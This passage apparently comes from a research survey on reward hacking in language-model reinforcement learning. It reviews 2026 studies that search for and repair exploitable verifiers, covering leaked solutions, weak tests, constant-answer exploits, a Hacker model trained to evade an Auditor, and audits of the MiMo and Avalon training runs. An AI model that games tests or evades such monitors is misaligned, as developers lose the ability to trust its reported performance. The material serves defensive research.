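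An experiment could test both predictions together by planting two detectable exploits in the same policy. One version of the policy would produce the first exploit more often, and another version the second. The experimenters would train both versions with four recipes that differ in problem order, learning rate and outputs per problem, and repeat each combination five times. Before these 40 runs, they would record which exploit has the higher exposure. They would also fit a simulator that tracks the two exploits separately, which SimHack's design allows, and record its forecast of when each would dominate.

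If the exposure ranking held under all four recipes and the onset moved as simulated, a designer could use exposure alone to choose which loophole to repair first, and would need the simulator only for timing. The order might instead change with the recipe, for example if the second exploit is unusually common on the first problems in training. A checker would then have to calculate exposure from the problems scheduled early in training, not from the whole set. The simulator might also predict takeovers, because it updates the competition between outcomes at every step. Lyu and colleagues' main runs averaged 4.8 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the 40 runs would take about 190 GPU-hours, plus the reference runs for the simulator.

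## Searching for exploits before training, and what still got through, 2026

Exposure and SimHack cover only known loopholes. To find new ones, developers can have a capable model try to earn the full reward without doing the task, then fix whatever it exploits and repeat the attack on the fixed version. In 2026, researchers did this mainly for tasks in which an agent works on a computer and tests serve as the verifier. Most of the flaws they found were answers the agent could get hold of, tests that checked too little, or tasks that were themselves broken.

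### How many tasks an attacker can exploit

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, attacked 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Three language models tried to pass each task's tests without solving the task or seeing the test code. A language-model judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as exploits and the rest as legitimate solutions. The exploits came from 409 tasks, 22% of the total. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the models exploited 47 of 89 tasks. The researchers checked the first 49 exploited tasks by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them.

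These models were told to cheat, so the 22% shows where exploits exist, but exposure also depends on how often a policy tries them. A search that uses a single model could also miss a whole kind of flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested 12 models on games with planted flaws. The models exploited a flaw in 17.2% of runs on average, but different models exploited different kinds. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, yet it exploited bugs in the game's code in 28% of runs.

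A passing attack isn't always an exploit, because the attacker may have solved the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked for this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a real bug in a public software project. Rajan ran each passing fix and the project's own fix on 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on any input.

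| Attacker | Tasks with a passing fix | Passing fix differs from the project's | Differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the project's fix | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stronger attacker more than doubled the rate on the same tests. Similarly, some proxies in earlier experiments failed only with more capable policies. The attackers in the first two rows saw the beginning of the project's fix, which a policy in training would not see. When Sonnet 5.5 didn't see it, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be the correct fix. The last column is the strictest, since a fix that differs only on an input the report never mentions may be a valid alternative. The 49 tasks came from two projects, so these rates don't describe coding tasks in general.

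Rajan also looked at solutions that developers had already used for training. One public dataset contains solutions that its developers kept because they passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of them with the correct fix, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, with the figure ranging from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the reviews. The rates in two other datasets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases. These rates count wrong solutions that passed, so they aren't directly comparable with the attack rates, which count tasks on which a wrong solution can pass.

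### Repairing a verifier without breaking it

Zeng and colleagues automated the repairs as well as the attacks:

1. Move the verifier to a separate, isolated computer environment, and copy over only the files that the task asks the agent to produce.
2. Let an attacking model read the verifier's code and try to earn the reward without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds by an exploit, have another model change the tests or restrict which files reach them.
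4. Accept the change only if a reviewer finds that the task's requirements are intact, all the known correct solutions still pass, and a fresh solver can pass from the task description alone.
5. Attack the new version, and continue until the attacker finds nothing or the rounds run out.

A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did this work on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers then attacked its output with stronger models to imitate a future policy more capable than today's checkers. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

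| Version of the tasks | Ordinary attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without help | Attacks that succeed with hints about known exploits | Attacks that succeed after reading the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Verifier separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

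Separating the verifier stopped most attacks based on known exploits but hardly affected an attacker that could read the verifier's code. Repeated search helped against that attacker. After 15 rounds, 63.1% of its attacks still succeeded, compared with 83.3% when the researchers collected up to 15 attacks first and then made a single repair with the same safeguards.

After 15 rounds, the unaided attacks that still worked were concentrated in 18 of the 102 tasks, where about two in three attacks succeeded. Across Terminal-Bench and two other collections, Opus 5 had originally exploited 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, 201 of them withstood three further attempts each. Three attempts have an 86% chance of missing an exploit that works once in 20 tries, but a policy that writes 16 outputs per problem during training would probably find it the first time it saw the task. Zeng and colleagues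 left training a policy on the repaired tasks to future work.

Repairs can also make a verifier reject correct work. Without the safeguards in step 4, the informed attacks succeeded slightly less often (57.5%), but the share of ordinary attempts that passed fell to 71.2%. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the correct fix. In a run that didn't filter out such tests, a language-model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were now repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

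Extensive manual repairs also leave flaws. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 original tasks, and Rajan still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from the new version. In contrast, an agent with an hour per task failed to exploit any of 61 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results such as fitted parameters. But when Rajan corrupted the reference results and submitted them, 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong ones. None of the attacks had found these five flaws. An attacker looks for a shortcut that passes, so it can overlook a grader that is too tolerant.

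### Training a searcher against a reward model

A learned reward model has no tests to rewrite. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained two networks against a reward model that stayed fixed. One, the Hacker, is a language model that learns to write answers with high rewards. The other, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal state for an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine. The Hacker maximizes the average of

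reward + λ ln A − β × KL(Hacker, starting policy).

The middle term is a penalty that grows as the Auditor becomes more suspicious, so the Hacker learns to avoid detection as well as to score highly. The last term is the usual drift penalty.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare each one with a pair of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected:

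suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the Hacker's reward minus the preferred answer's, divided by the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected one's. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, inside the reward model, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. The suspicion is then 1.5 if C is 0.25, and zero if C is 1. This rule could mistake a better answer for an exploit if that answer improves on the rejected one in an unusual way.

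The trained Auditor is then used in ordinary training, where the policy receives reward × A^γ. A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. If γ is 1 and A is 0.1, a reward of 4 shrinks to 0.4. For comparison, the researchers also used the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model before training the policy. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Behaviour | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained first | Auditor used during training |
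|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when the user wrongly disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Both methods reduced hacking, but keeping the Auditor active worked better than repairing the reward model beforehand. Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed coding tests almost five times as often as before training. The study also doesn't measure how well the search finds unknown flaws, because the researchers chose three failures that were already well known. The check takes substantial compute, since the Hacker must also be trained with reinforcement learning.

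The search revealed a risk in checking tasks one at a time. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy.

### MiMo-V2.6: a search that ended with no exploits

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a search for exploits before a large training run. In early experiments on coding tasks, the policy had often obtained a published fix and copied it. Xiaomi removed leftover files that could reveal solutions and restricted internet access. It then had a "hack agent" look for remaining exploits, and repeated the cleanup and search until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training, and later rounds kept finding more.

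Xiaomi plots the share of environments found hackable in each cleanup round, but its text gives only the final value, zero. During the final run, confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of outputs for both the larger and the smaller model. Each training step used about 25,000 outputs, so if the percentage covers them all, up to about 500 per step could have been hacks.

This figure doesn't measure how many flaws the search missed. A grading agent set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, which discouraged the policy from repeating them. Xiaomi had also already trained the model on examples in which it recognized and corrected such behaviour, so the low rate may partly reflect a more honest model. The grading agent confirmed a hack when it found evidence that the policy had relied on a leaked or outside answer, so the rate may leave out wrong solutions that passed weak tests. Xiaomi also used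 audits during training to guide further repairs, but doesn't report how many environments needed them.

### Avalon-M1: 305 fixes during training

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence of missed exploits in *Avalon-M1*. At the company General Reasoning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, where up to nine copies of it worked together and shared a reward. They audited the environments before launch and then every one to three days during the run. Each later audit covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Among other things, they looked for signs that agents had gained access to the answers and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning credit.

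During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code. The table shows how many repositories needed each kind of fix. Some needed several kinds.

| Kind of fault | Repositories |
|---|---|
| **Reward hacks** | |
| Feedback reveals the answer or details of hidden tests | 60 |
| Agents can recover the solution from files, project history or the internet | 14 |
| A program meant to be new relies on an existing one | 15 |
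| A program contains stored answers to known inputs | 2 |
| A constant or copied answer earns much of the credit | 16 |
| The reward favours unwanted behaviour, such as needless tool calls | 11 |
| **Faults in running and grading** | |
| Technical failures end sessions | 49 |
| The language-model grader fails | 11 |
| Grading is wrong or the task is broken | 34 |
| The task list is faulty | 3 |
| An input that earns no grade ends the session | 24 |
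| The environment grades repeat submissions again | 48 |
| Agents interfere with each other's files or grading | 24 |
| The environment hides results or blocks honest work | 23 |

The 305 fixes are therefore not 305 exploits. Some repaired crashes, and a leak in the feedback doesn't prove that the policy used it. The fixes also don't give a miss rate, because Zarov and colleagues don't say how many faults they found before launch. Counting each fix as one fault, the share of known faults that got through would be 23% if the earlier audits had removed 1,000, and 86% if they had removed 50. The taxonomy doesn't separate faults that were visible before launch from those that only appeared once many agents were running, but Zarov and colleagues say that many kinds of fault were first found in training sessions rather than in code review.

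When one exploit was blocked, agents often found another, as in the experiments with blocked patterns in the previous section. In one environment, Zarov and colleagues removed the project history that contained the solutions. A later audit found that agents had obtained the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

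Some of these faults needed no trained policy to find. One task was to write graphics software, and 93% of the visible test cases for one function expected it to report a failure. A function that always reported failure accounted for about 80% of each of the three highest scores, which were about twice as high as the best honest one. Scoring a few trivial programs before training would have exposed this. For tasks that separate valid from invalid inputs, Zarov and colleagues changed the credit to

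J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1.

A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, even if 93% of the inputs are invalid, and random guessing also averages zero.

The audits also covered other developers' environments, and found that 519 of 2,698 tasks (19%) in an openly available set of MiMo coding tasks still contained the solution in the project's files. This may not be the set that Xiaomi's hack agent had cleared, so the finding doesn't prove that the agent missed them. It is still useful as an outside observation, because the other figures on both training runs come from the developers, who each chose what to count as a hack or a fault and how to detect it.

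### When leaky tests made little difference

Rajan's audit measured how often tests accept wrong solutions, but not what happens when a policy trains on those tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this in a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and analyses fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The reward came from either the original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about 105 per task. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each condition five times for 400 steps.

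Zhang then scored both groups of policies on new tasks using the stricter kind of test. The policies trained on strict tests did only 0.20 percentage points better. The upper 95% limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance for calling the leaky tests no worse. In similar experiments with two other small models, the differences were also within the margin.

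The original tests did reward wrong solutions during training, and Zhang had predicted where this would happen. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the starting policy and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. The rank correlation between this count and the number of wrong solutions rewarded in training was 0.80. The original tests also made the reward look 8.37 points better than the stricter tests would have.

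By the first section's definition, most of these flags were false alarms, because training didn't make the wrong solutions more common. Their share started at its long-run level, then stayed flat with two of the models and fell with the third. This fits the account in which a policy inherits a verifier's false positives without amplifying them. The errors were also varied. The largest group Zhang examined contained 55 different wrong programs, none of which looked like deliberate hacking. Training may therefore have had no single pattern to reinforce, whereas a lone "{" that a judge accepts on most problems is a much easier pattern to learn.

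Some of the solutions that appeared wrong were correct. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded solutions that had failed the stricter tests in the main experiment and confirmed that 48% were wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that leaky tests are harmless in larger projects. Zhang cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives in arithmetic tasks led to anything from a lower plateau to complete collapse, depending on the pattern of errors. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and could only write a short program, though rewarded errors didn't grow even in a run twice as long. The Avalon agents could also search files, use the internet and run for hours, which gave them shortcuts that the MBPP policies didn't have.
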